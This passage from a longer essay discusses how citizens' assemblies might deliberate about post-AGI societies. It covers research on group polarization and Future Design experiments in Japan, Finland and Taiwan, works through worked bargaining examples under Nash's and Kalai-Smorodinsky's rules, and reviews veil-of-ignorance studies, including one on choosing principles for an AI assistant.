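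So people with no special training can reason in detail about a machine that nobody has built. But Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that their own method narrowed which problems jurors could raise, discouraged some ways of knowing, and risked producing results that resembled the generic principles experts already write. The question for the jury was what should guide such a system and what lines it must not cross. A juror who thought that neighbours should share power among themselves, or that the city should build enough of it, would have had to dispute the question before answering it.

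An exercise on post-singularity societies could easily repeat this mistake. If organizers ask how an AI government should treat people, participants will propose sensible safeguards, and someone may later cite these as evidence that citizens accept such a government. Letting participants rewrite the question in the first session would reduce this risk but make the results harder to compare between groups.

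All three exercises involved things people already knew. Taiwanese participants had seen the advertisements, Brussels residents have sat in the dark, and about 70% of deliberators had tried a chatbot by the end of the 2023 forum. Some of the change in the deliberators' views may have come from using chatbots rather than discussing them. Participants asked about a society without jobs could not try it out between the first and second questionnaires. The exercises are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can handle technical material, but weak evidence of how far, and in which direction, their views would move on a remote question. Some organisers, as in the Finnish region of Satakunta, try to make the distant future feel closer by asking participants to speak as people who will live in it.

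### Extremes, quiet voices and divided experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Members hear mostly arguments for the majority's view, and those who want the others' approval move towards it. With David Schkade and Reid Hastie, he tested this on about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, Boulder residents were more liberal, Colorado Springs residents were more conservative, and opinions within the groups were more alike.

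The usual reply is that those groups had no lottery to mix them, no balanced briefing and no facilitator. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin and colleagues, examined 2,601 cases from 21 deliberative polls, each case being one group's discussion of one issue. Groups did not routinely become more extreme, and their members' views grew only slightly more alike. James Fishkin, a co-author, runs deliberative polls himself, so a check by outsiders would be welcome. If these findings hold, the intraclass correlation in a well-run poll is usually far below 0.3. At 0.05, the 600 people in the earlier example would count as nearly 390.

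A lottery provides less protection when the public leans heavily one way. If 20% of people favour a world without work, about 7% of random groups of 12 will contain nobody who does, and more than a quarter will contain at most one. In an assembly with 50 groups, three or four would discuss the end of work without hearing from anyone who favours it. Organisers can prevent this by assigning at least two supporters to every group. Supporters would then be overrepresented in those groups, but the final count would still come from the whole assembly.

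The political scientist Lynn Sanders makes a different objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argues that people listen more readily to someone who speaks calmly, in general terms and seems well informed, and that people with more education and status are more likely to speak this way. She cites research on American juries, where men spoke more than women and were far more likely to become foreman. A group can therefore follow its confident members while believing it has followed the best argument.

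A group's rules can affect how much each member speaks. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 groups of five people discuss how to divide money (*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, 2012). Outnumbered women spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority, but the gap largely disappeared when the group had to be unanimous. Taiwan's rule about convincing the rest of the table may have helped quiet members in the same way. Software that manages the queue can also equalise speaking time, but it can't ensure that people listen to each other.

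Sanders would give more room to testimony, in which people describe their lives to others without having to make an argument. This seems especially useful in a discussion of life after AGI, where a programmer who knows the vocabulary will sound like an expert on the future even though he isn't one, while a woman who has spent ten years caring for her mother knows more than he does about what it is like to be needed without being paid.

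The third problem is that AI experts disagree about whether machines will do nearly all work in ten years, in fifty or never, and about whether people could still control those machines. Experts on waste collection, by contrast, can tell a Brussels assembly roughly what a new sorting plant would cost. Putting one optimist and one pessimist on the panel may misrepresent how opinion is divided among researchers, even though it looks balanced. Participants may also learn only that nobody knows what will happen.

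Organisers can partly avoid the experts' disagreement over forecasts by asking conditional questions. For example, they can ask participants what they would want if machines could do nearly every job and the income from them reached everyone. They can then change one condition, so that the income reaches only some people, and ask again. Comparing the answers shows the group which of their preferences depend on the disputed forecast. But conditional questions can't help with disputes about what is possible. If some experts think that nobody could reliably control an AI government, participants can't treat a controllable one as an option known to be available.

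### Landemore's assembly and the larger question

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies said the AI race was going too fast, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and national governments. They describe the race as a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their posts. Each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will take the hare if he stops trusting the others. The stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

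A modest gain in trust can change what every hunter does, without anyone forcing them. In an invented example, a share of the stag is worth three hares, so a hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else will stay is better than one in three. If there are five others and he thinks each is 80% likely to stay, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 32.8%, and he goes after the hare. If he trusts each of them at 90%, the chance is 59% and he stays.

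Landemore and Tang think this trust requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, but a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators whom the companies invited in and who judge by the companies' own risk limits. An assembly that belongs to nobody might have more credibility. This is an interesting answer to a problem that proposals for a slowdown often leave vague, but it depends on the claim that everyone prefers safety to winning, since no witness would change the mind of a government that would rather win.

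Whether the same assembly could also ask what society to aim for is a separate question. But how long people would be willing to wait depends on what they hope AI will bring, since a slower pace could delay cures for diseases as well as dangers. Members would end up discussing what the time is for even if it weren't on the agenda.

Disagreement about the good society differs from a stag hunt because the nurse and the farmer could trust each other completely and still want different things. An assembly that vouches for the pace must also be credible to both Washington and Beijing. If it announced that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, at least one of them might conclude that it had taken sides. It would be safer to leave the larger question of what a good society is to a second body, or at least to a later session with new members.

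Landemore's essay from August fits that second job better because it starts from the question of what AI is for. She proposes three stages. First, AI models would consult a very large number of people and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. People would then discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore would prefer to go straight to the slower human process but doubts there is time. Using AI as a mediator creates other problems, and she concedes that models have values that could flatten the world's differences.

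Landemore would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Someone could answer all of these in detail without saying whether people should have to work, or whether digital minds should vote. Such questions would be easy to add in the second and third stages, where participants have time to consider a scenario. The result would not bind anyone. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring. A statement about distant societies probably shouldn't be binding, since it would be hard to justify imposing it on future people.

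Who convenes the assembly would matter a great deal. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wanted the United Nations to commission global deliberations, with AI leaders among those designing and running them. Their newer proposal requires independence from AI companies, which makes sense for a body that has to watch them. The companies have at least as strong an interest in the question of what society to want, because they would own the machines.

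*Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book in The Nation, argues that her wider plan to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot would remove what makes democracy democratic. The objection is weaker against a global assembly, because there is no elected world parliament to replace, but it still applies within countries. People who were not drawn can't vote the assembly out, which is another reason to let it advise on the shape of society and leave decisions to voters.

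Holding the assembly too early is also a risk. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later. People might have cited its conclusions for decades as a reason not to revisit the question. An assembly on post-singularity societies would know even less about its subject, so its first resolution could set a date for the next assembly, like MacAskill's reauthorisation clauses. It could also focus on limits. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set bounds in advance for officials who may have to act quickly in an emergency. A group that can't agree on an ideal society might still agree that no government may make an irreversible choice about work or ownership during a crisis.

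Other designs divide the task or use existing bodies. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and global commons, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. Each agenda would be manageable, but people's views on work depend on who owns the machines, so a jury that considered work without ownership, or ownership without work, could easily give an answer it would regret. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the option of paying existing assemblies to take up AI questions, such as asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental impact. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first subject. Adding a session on future societies to such a body would cost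 much less than setting up a new one.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot, who would get three months of training and serve for two years. The council would choose three "constitutions", the documents that guide how AI models behave, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Because their decision would have consequences, members would have a reason to take the work seriously that participants in a weekend forum on the year 2080 lack. Three months would also give them time to hear experts disagree and then call them back. But the council could only pick from texts that others had written, and rules about how a chatbot behaves don't settle who owns it. An assembly on future societies could borrow the long training and the fixed term, but should let its members write some of the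 options.

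## Speaking for people who will live later

Even an assembly with members from every region and income group can't include the unborn people who would live in the society it designs. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan developed a method called Future Design to represent them. Organisers ask some participants to be "imaginary future persons", who think and argue as people living decades from now, and to negotiate with others who speak for the present. The imaginary future persons have to infer what future people would want because they can't ask them.

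### A game between groups that never meet

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea on students at Kochi University of Technology. In each of twelve chains, five groups of three students made decisions one after another. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options, A and B, and to divide the money among its members. For the first group, A paid 3,600 yen and B paid 2,700 yen. Each time a group chose A, both payments fell by 900 yen for every later group in the chain.

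| Group | Every group takes A | Every group takes B | Only the first takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen | 3,600 yen |
| Second | 2,700 yen | 2,700 yen | 1,800 yen |
| Third | 1,800 yen | 2,700 yen | 1,800 yen |
| Fourth | 900 yen | 2,700 yen | 1,800 yen |
| Fifth | 0 yen | 2,700 yen | 1,800 yen |
| Total | 9,000 yen | 13,500 yen | 10,800 yen |

A group that chooses A gains 900 yen (300 yen per member), but every later group loses 900 yen. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so nobody can choose B in the hope of a favour in return.

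In five of the chains, the three students simply discussed the choice. In the other seven, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This representative received a share of the present group's money, like the other two. The instructions referred only to groups and subgroups, not to generations. Students could see the earlier choices in their chain on a whiteboard, but they did not know how many groups would follow.

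Seven of the 25 groups without a representative (28%) chose B, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60%). Some increase is unsurprising when one member in three has instructions to speak for the later groups, but the other two members were also more likely to favour B. Just before the decision, 54% of them did, compared with 28% of students in groups without a representative. About 30% of the representatives ended up favouring A despite the instructions on their card.

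After the game, the students answered a questionnaire that identifies prosocial people, who care about other people's gains and about equality. In groups where at least one member was not prosocial, 13 of 21 with a representative chose B, and none of the 9 without a representative did. In groups where all three members were prosocial, 8 of 14 with a representative chose B, as did 7 of 16 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. A representative therefore seems to help most in groups that would otherwise pay little attention to people who will live later. But the choice the students had just made may have influenced their answers to the questionnaire.

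The evidence is weaker than 60 decisions would suggest, because groups in the same chain could see and copy one another. Counting each chain once leaves five chains without representatives and seven with them. Randomly reassigning these twelve chains to the two conditions would produce a gap at least as large as the real one about 5% of the time.

Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have tried to do what they thought the professors wanted. One person probably has more influence in a group of three than in a larger one. The students could see some of the later participants in the waiting room, which makes it easier to care about them than about strangers in the next century.

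### Repeating the experiment

In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) adapted the game for single players, who each made choices in 36 situations. In their "future ahead and back" procedure, the player first takes the place of the next person and says what that person would want from the one before. The player then returns to her own place and decides. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* that this procedure made people 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Players had no group to argue with them, so group pressure can't fully explain results like these.

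Results outside Japan are mixed. Kuo and colleagues report that in Bangladesh, imaginary future persons significantly affected people in rural areas but had little effect on people in cities. In another experiment, imagining future generations did not make participants more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether the organisations worked on climate change or on a short-term problem such as air pollution.

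Kuo and colleagues ran their own test online with 950 people in Taiwan at the end of 2021. About half of them imagined taking a time machine to Taiwan in 2050 and wrote down what they found there, such as the scenery, the air and how people lived. Kuo and colleagues then brought them back to the present and told them that they now represented future generations. The rest skipped this part. Everyone compared four carbon taxes with no carbon tax. Those who had imagined the trip were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose each tax over no tax.

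This held even for the least popular tax, which would have raised electricity bills and sent all the revenue to the treasury. But respondents didn't have to pay the tax they chose, and everyone received the same small voucher regardless of their choice. The treatment also combined the imagined journey with a reminder that present emissions affect the future climate, so the reminder may have caused much of the effect. A better comparison group would have read the reminder without taking the journey.

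Timilsina and colleagues, whose analysis of the laboratory discussions Kuo and colleagues summarise, also found a reason other than selfishness for hesitating to choose the sustainable option. Some groups worried that a later group might waste what they had saved. Citizens planning for a distant society could similarly worry that if they accept slower AI development for their grandchildren's sake, the next government might abandon the slower pace.

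### Residents of 2060 in Yahaba

Kobayashi's *Future Design Research* gives Yahaba, a Japanese commuter town of about 27,000 people, as a typical example of the method. In 2015, researchers set out to compile a plan for the town that ran to 2060. Residents met six times over half a year. Some spoke for the present and others for the people of 2060, and the two sides negotiated a plan.

The groups clashed at first. Those speaking for the present mostly wanted to solve current problems, while those speaking for 2060 wanted to use resources the town already had. *For the Sake of the Future* (2021), a Finnish study, notes that the sample was very small and that the exercise was not designed as an experiment, so the groups might have disagreed even without these roles.

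In early 2017, Yahaba tried a version in which each participant represented both present and future residents. The organisers invited 1,000 residents at random and took the first 26 who accepted. Four groups discussed public housing or public buildings in three sessions about a month apart. In the first session they spoke as themselves. In the second they spoke as citizens of 2050, at their present age, and wore happi coats (short Japanese festival jackets) to remind them of the role. In the third they could choose their standpoint, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation.

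Participants' answers became more self-reflective, and the researchers concluded that people could hold present and future viewpoints at the same time. Playing both parts also avoids a long negotiation between two sides. But everyone played the parts in the same order and there was no comparison group, so three sessions of thinking about housing might have had a similar effect on their own. Only 20 of the 26 participants filled in the last questionnaire.

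### Half an assembly travels to 2050

The Regional Citizens' Assembly in Satakunta, in south-west Finland, had a comparison group. In September 2020, 55 residents met online for four hours to discuss the region's plan for 2050. Of the 6,000 people who received the first survey, 281 had volunteered, but most dropped out after the pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the event and move it online. University graduates were overrepresented.

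The researchers randomly assigned participants to ten small groups. In five groups, people first listened to a recording that told them to imagine being in their home surroundings in 2050 without having aged. It asked whether they saw anything familiar, what they would talk about with those close to them and what they would read in the news. They wrote down their thoughts but did not share them. The recording then asked what people in 2050 would want people in 2020 to do. The other five groups went straight to the discussion.

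Deliberation had a clearer effect than the journey. In *For the Sake of the Future*, participants rated whether planners should think mainly of current residents (0) or future ones (10). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55, with no significant difference between those who had travelled and those who hadn't. Time travellers became more likely to say that they sometimes imagined how things would look to future generations, but the researchers had just asked them to do that. They didn't find it any easier than the others to imagine life in 2050 or to take future people's perspective.

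Participants as a whole also became slightly more willing to accept lower living standards or higher taxes for future generations. They were then asked to make a concrete choice about floods, a recurring danger in Satakunta. They could prevent 20 floods in their own generation and 10 in the next, 10 in their own and 20 in the next, or none in their own and 30 in the next. But neither the discussion nor the journey significantly changed what they chose.

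In *Hopes over fears* (2023), Leino and Kulha examined how the same participants felt about the region's future. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

| Emotion | With the journey, before and after | Without it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 3.56, 3.93 | 3.35, 3.77 |
| Compassion | 2.81, 3.37 | 3.35, 3.27 |
| Fear | 2.44, 2.00 | 2.00, 1.92 |
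| Worry | 3.19, 2.81 | 2.81, 2.81 |

Hope rose by about the same amount in both conditions. Of the seven emotions in the survey, only compassion changed by significantly different amounts in the two conditions, and that may well be luck. If the journey had no effect and the seven tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one difference at the 5% level. The travellers also started with much less compassion than the others and finished at almost the same level, so their compassion may simply have moved back towards the average.

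More than half of the travellers Leino and Kulha interviewed said that the exercise helped them think further ahead, but some found it hard or said it made little difference. With fewer than 30 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only part of Future Design, because nobody in Satakunta had to negotiate on behalf of the people of 2050, as residents of Yahaba had done for months. The assembly is good evidence against expecting much from a short recording, but weaker evidence about the effect of giving someone the job of speaking for the future and holding them to it.

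### Clients nobody can describe

Someone who speaks for Yahaba's residents in 2060 can predict much about their situation. People will still drink water, the pipes will have aged, and somebody will have to pay for new ones. The students' task was easier still, since they all knew that later groups wanted money, and a chart showed the exact losses.

Now suppose organisers ask the nurse to speak for someone living in 2150, after the singularity. That person might expect to live for 500 years or might exist as software, and technology might have changed what people enjoy. *Carbon Pricing is not Unjust* considers the objection that leaving future people out of an assembly is especially bad because their preferences may be very different from ours. But nobody can ask them what they will want. This is a much bigger problem for a group deciding whether people should have to work than for one deciding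 climate policy, since nearly everyone wants to avoid drought and floods.

It isn't even clear whom the nurse would represent. In the game, the later groups would get their turn whatever the present group chose, but whether digital minds ever exist may depend on what people decide now. A participant who speaks for them will probably oppose a law against creating them. If nobody speaks for them, the law may pass, although if it works, no digital minds will ever exist to object to it. The organisers would therefore influence the answer just by assigning the roles.

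They would also have to decide how much each role counts. *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* notes that showing that a group can't deliberate for itself does not settle how much weight its interests should have, or which institution should give them that weight. Weighting groups by population would work fairly well for a town in 2060, but if digital minds outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, it would leave the humans with almost no say.

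### Present values in costume

A sceptic could say that people who put on the happi coat will still express their own values. Speaking for 2150, the nurse will describe people who treasure their freedom, and the farmer will describe people who long to be useful. People misjudge what their own tastes will be in ten years, so they are unlikely to do better with the tastes of strangers in a century. The role could also make matters worse, because it gives an ordinary opinion the authority of future generations, and nobody from 2150 can contradict it. Researchers who interviewed participants after earlier exercises found that playing a future resident had left the participants feeling intellectually superior, which won't make them more cautious about what they claim to know.

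Defenders of Future Design can reply that it needs only a change of stance. The representatives in Kochi knew no more about the later groups than the other students did. All of them had seen the same chart, but choices changed once somebody had the job of speaking for the people who would lose. On this view, it doesn't matter that the nurse can't picture 2150, as long as she keeps asking what a decision would do to the people living then.

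The reply is convincing when people know what would harm later generations but give it too little weight, as with a carbon tax or water pipes. The nurse and the farmer, however, disagree about what would be good for the people of 2150, and a new stance gives them no new information about that. Neither is sacrificing those people for a bit of extra money.

Imaginary future persons could still have a narrower role in an assembly on post-singularity societies, speaking for interests that very different beings would probably share. A digital mind and a 300-year-old human may have little in common, but both could object if people in the 2030s had used up the resources they needed or adopted a constitution that nobody could amend. The nurse could speak for them on these points with some confidence, though she would have much less reason to claim that they want a ten-hour working week. Her best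 question about any rule is whether the people who inherit it could repeal it, which is close to what MacAskill wants from a way station.

Organisers can also check how far participants are presenting their own views as those of future people. They could record everyone's own views beforehand and then choose at random who speaks for the people of 2150. Suppose 100 people get the role, and 60 of them personally oppose a world without work. If 57 of those 60 say that the people of 2150 would oppose it too, and only 4 of the other 40 do, participants are mostly repeating what they already thought. If people on both sides start to demand a right to reopen the question, although few had mentioned it before, the role has probably had some effect. Even then, they might agree only because they all grew up in the same country.

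Participants might rely less on guesswork in this role if they looked backwards first. Kuo and colleagues describe some Future Design exercises in which participants judge past decisions and notice their gratitude or regret before they imagine the future. A participant might be grateful for a park that the town laid out in 1900 and appalled by a marriage law from the same year. She could reasonably conclude that later people will thank her more for things they can use than for rules about how to live. But the lesson depends on who picks the examples. An organiser who chose a wise old law and an ugly old park would teach the opposite. Kuo and colleagues left this step out in Taiwan partly because they weren't sure which examples would be suitable.

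Even a well-prepared representative of future people has little to bargain with. The students who spoke for later groups had no veto, so the other two members could outvote them and take the 3,600 yen. Future people can't walk out of the talks or withhold anything that people today need. The other participants can therefore ignore their representatives unless organisers give those representatives a veto or a fixed share of the votes.

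## Negotiating between different ideals

Citizens who speak for themselves have more to bargain with, because each can refuse to agree. In a vote on whether anyone should have to work, the farmer's ballot counts as much as that of someone who barely cares, and neither can say what he would give up to win. In a negotiation, the farmer might offer to stop opposing a basic income if his valley may organise itself around shared work. His offer would show that he cares more about how his neighbours live than about what people do in the city. If he then rejected every deal that let his neighbours' children leave the valley, the others would learn that he wants more than to be left alone.

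### Trading across issues

Two sides that disagree on every issue can still make a deal by trading across issues if they care most about different ones. Each gives way on what matters less to it and gets its way on what matters more. Usually many such deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, so they still have to choose one.

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

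(value of the deal to A − A's disagreement point) × (value of the deal to B − B's disagreement point)

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns a number to every object for how much it is worth to him. Under Nash's rule, which picks the trade with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 by his own numbers and Jack gains 5 by his, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because if he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of only 56. The rule therefore favours the side that has gained less, but only if the other side doesn't lose too much.

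Nash derived the rule from conditions he thought any reasonable bargain should meet. No other deal should be better for both sides. If the two sides are in the same position, they should gain equally. If some deals they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice should stay the same.

To prove that only the product rule fits, Nash rescales each side's numbers so that the deal with the highest product gives both sides a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the one that gives 1 each could produce a product above 1. He then imagines a larger, symmetrical set of deals, still with no gains that add up to more than 2. The two sides would settle on 1 each in that set, and removing the imaginary deals should not change their choice.

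Rescaling makes no difference, so nobody has to decide whether a point means as much to Jack as to Bill. But Nash also assumes that the bargainers are equally skilful, fully know each other's preferences, and cannot affect each other's well-being without consent. People who disagree about the future of the world seldom meet any of these conditions.

### Earth, space and digital minds

*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two ideals that are hard to reconcile. On a "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might contain nothing people care about, even if nothing in it is cruel. Others think a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in it. The thread raises the possibility that the two camps could trade.

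For example, suppose side A leans towards the first view and side B towards the second. Each side divides 100 points among three issues based on how much it wants to get its way on each.

| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, which A would keep low-tech | 30 | 10 |
| Space | 10 | 40 |
| Digital minds, which A wants to ban everywhere and B wants to allow | 60 | 50 |

If the talks fail, each side gets zero. Earth should go to A and space to B, since each side cares far more about its own prize than about the other's. Neither can easily give way on digital minds, so they agree to a lottery. Nash explicitly allows for this, since a fair bargain can consist of using chance to decide who benefits. If *p* is the chance that A wins and the ban takes effect, then:

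- A expects 30 + 60*p* points.
- B expects 40 + 50(1 − *p*) = 90 − 50*p* points.
- The product is (30 + 60*p*)(90 − 50*p*) = 2,700 + 3,900*p* − 3,000*p*².

The product is highest when *p* = 3,900 / 6,000, or 65%. A then expects 69 points and B expects 57.5. A has the better odds partly because B already gets more from space than A gets from Earth.

Other reasonable rules lead to different odds. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions. Its rule gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Here each could have hoped for 100 points, so both get the same number of points.

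| How the sides decide | Chance of the ban | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue, with A's side larger | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss on each issue | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Nash's rule | 65% | 69 | 57.5 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | 55% | 63 | 63 |
| Nash's rule, if A is sure of 20 points without a deal | 82% | 79 | 49 |

Both sides do better under either bargaining rule than if they toss a coin for everything. They gain by swapping Earth for space, which is easy because people can divide territory and resources. But a ban on digital minds everywhere can't be divided this way. A single digital mind in a distant galaxy would break it, so A can't satisfy its wish within its own territory, however large.

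Organisers should therefore ask A's supporters whether they really want digital minds banned everywhere. Suppose 45 of their 60 points are for keeping digital minds out of the solar system and only 15 are for keeping them out of everywhere else, while B gives 10 points to allowing them in the solar system and 40 to allowing them elsewhere. A could then have Earth and a local ban, worth 75 points, and B could have space and digital minds far away, worth 80. Both would do better than under the lottery, so they wouldn't need to hold one. But if A's supporters think that creating digital minds is a crime like slavery, doing it farther away won't answer their objection.

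A lottery also works only if the loser keeps to the deal after the draw. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that a lottery is the standard answer when two groups claim the same holy site, but that it is unclear how anyone would set up or enforce one on this scale. If A loses and is left with 30 points, it would do better to break the deal whenever it could get more than 30 on its own.

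The last row of the table shows how strongly the result depends on what each side can fall back on. Suppose A could keep part of the Earth low-tech whether or not B agreed, and this was worth 20 points to A. The product becomes (10 + 60*p*)(90 − 50*p*), and the chance for A that maximizes it rises to about 82%. Having the fallback is enough to raise A's chance, even if A never uses it and its ideals are no more attractive than before.

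The calculation also gives A and B equal weight, however many people support each. Organisers could instead treat every citizen as a party and multiply everyone's gains together. With two supporters of A for every supporter of B, the ban becomes certain, but B's supporters keep all of space, whereas a majority vote would have left them with nothing. They would keep all of space even if outnumbered nine to one, because A's supporters care so little about it.

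### Why people might misstate their points

B can get a better result by lying. Suppose it claims that space is worth only 20 points to it and digital minds are worth 70. It still gets space, because A wants space even less, but it now seems to gain little from it, so the chance of a ban falls from 65% to 39%. Measured by its true values, B expects about 70 points, up from 57.5, and A's expected points drop to about 54.

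A can also hide how much it wants the Earth. If both sides put all 100 points on digital minds, the organisers couldn't tell that one side wanted Earth and the other wanted space, and might give each side the one it cares about less.

The collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games* reprints two papers on this problem, by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) and by Joel Sobel (1981). Crawford and Varian studied two people who report their own preferences and then divide a single good under Nash's rule. Someone who reports disliking risk gets a smaller share, so each does best by claiming not to mind risk at all.

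### Agreeing on rules before knowing one's place

People misstate their points because they know which side they are on. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, they would choose principles without knowing their own position, so they could not favour themselves. Rawls thought they would adopt the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average well-being.

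Political scientists tested this with real groups. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) brought together 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

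In the basic version, five students learned about four principles and had to pass a test on them. They could maximise the lowest income (the floor), maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a minimum floor, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between rich and poor. They practised on income distributions like these:

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average, if the five income classes are equal in size |
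|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Someone who maximises the floor picks distribution 4, and someone who maximises the average picks distribution 1. Someone who insists on a floor of $14,000 and then maximises the average picks distribution 3. Compared with distribution 4, this gives the poorest class $1,000 less but raises the average by $3,000.

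After choosing individually, each student drew a slip that assigned an income class, and was paid a dollar for every $10,000 of that income. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. Students could also propose their own principles. If they agreed unanimously, their principle determined which distributions they could be paid from, and who got which income was random. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

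Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the floor, ten chose to maximise the average, and about three in four chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed floor. Students wanted nobody to go hungry, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to become rich.

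So people could agree on a principle, as Rawls thought, but they didn't choose the one he predicted. Their agreement also left open how high the income floor should be. A very low floor amounts to maximising average income, and a very high one comes close to Rawls's principle. Groups in the three North American locations set average floors between about $10,300 and $11,300, while the Polish groups averaged about $19,700. A citizens' assembly that unanimously endorsed "a decent minimum for everyone" might still have to resolve most of its disagreement, over how high that minimum should be.

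Frohlich and Oppenheimer knew that small payments were a weak substitute for lifetime incomes. They ran versions of the experiment with a wider spread of incomes, with a $40 credit that students could lose, and without any mention of justice. But they couldn't make students forget who they were. One student opposed settling for an average income because he expected to earn a lot after age fifty.

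### A veil for choosing an AI's principles

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for a larger harvest. An AI assistant could either help the players on the worst fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those on the best fields. Some participants chose which principle the assistant would follow before they knew their own field, and others chose afterwards.

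In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. The veil made the odds of that choice 2.2 to 9.3 times as high. In the second study, with 890 participants, the odds were 2.6 times as high. At that ratio, if 50% of the people who knew their field had made that choice, about 72% of those behind the veil would have.

The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked which principle they would want for another round. They were most interested in people who would now lose by sticking to their earlier choice. In the second study, 66% of such people who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil stuck to that principle, compared with only 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Those who had chosen the largest harvest mostly switched, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

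This suggests that agreements reached behind a veil might last, but the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their principle, and some may have wanted to seem consistent. Weidinger and colleagues also found that mentioning fairness predicted people's choices much better than their attitude to risk did. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call that fair.

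The experiment involved no negotiation either. One person decided for the whole group, and the other three "players" were computer bots, though only participants in the fourth study were told this in advance. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer clearly affected the choice. Participants also had only two options, so the majority who helped the worst-off might have preferred a guaranteed minimum with the largest harvest above it, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixtures.

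In both experiments, people didn't know their place in a society, but they still knew their own idea of a good one. The farmer, not knowing his income, may want an income floor in case he is poor, but he still believes that work belongs in a good life. To bargain fairly over ideals, he would have to choose rules without knowing which ideal he would hold.

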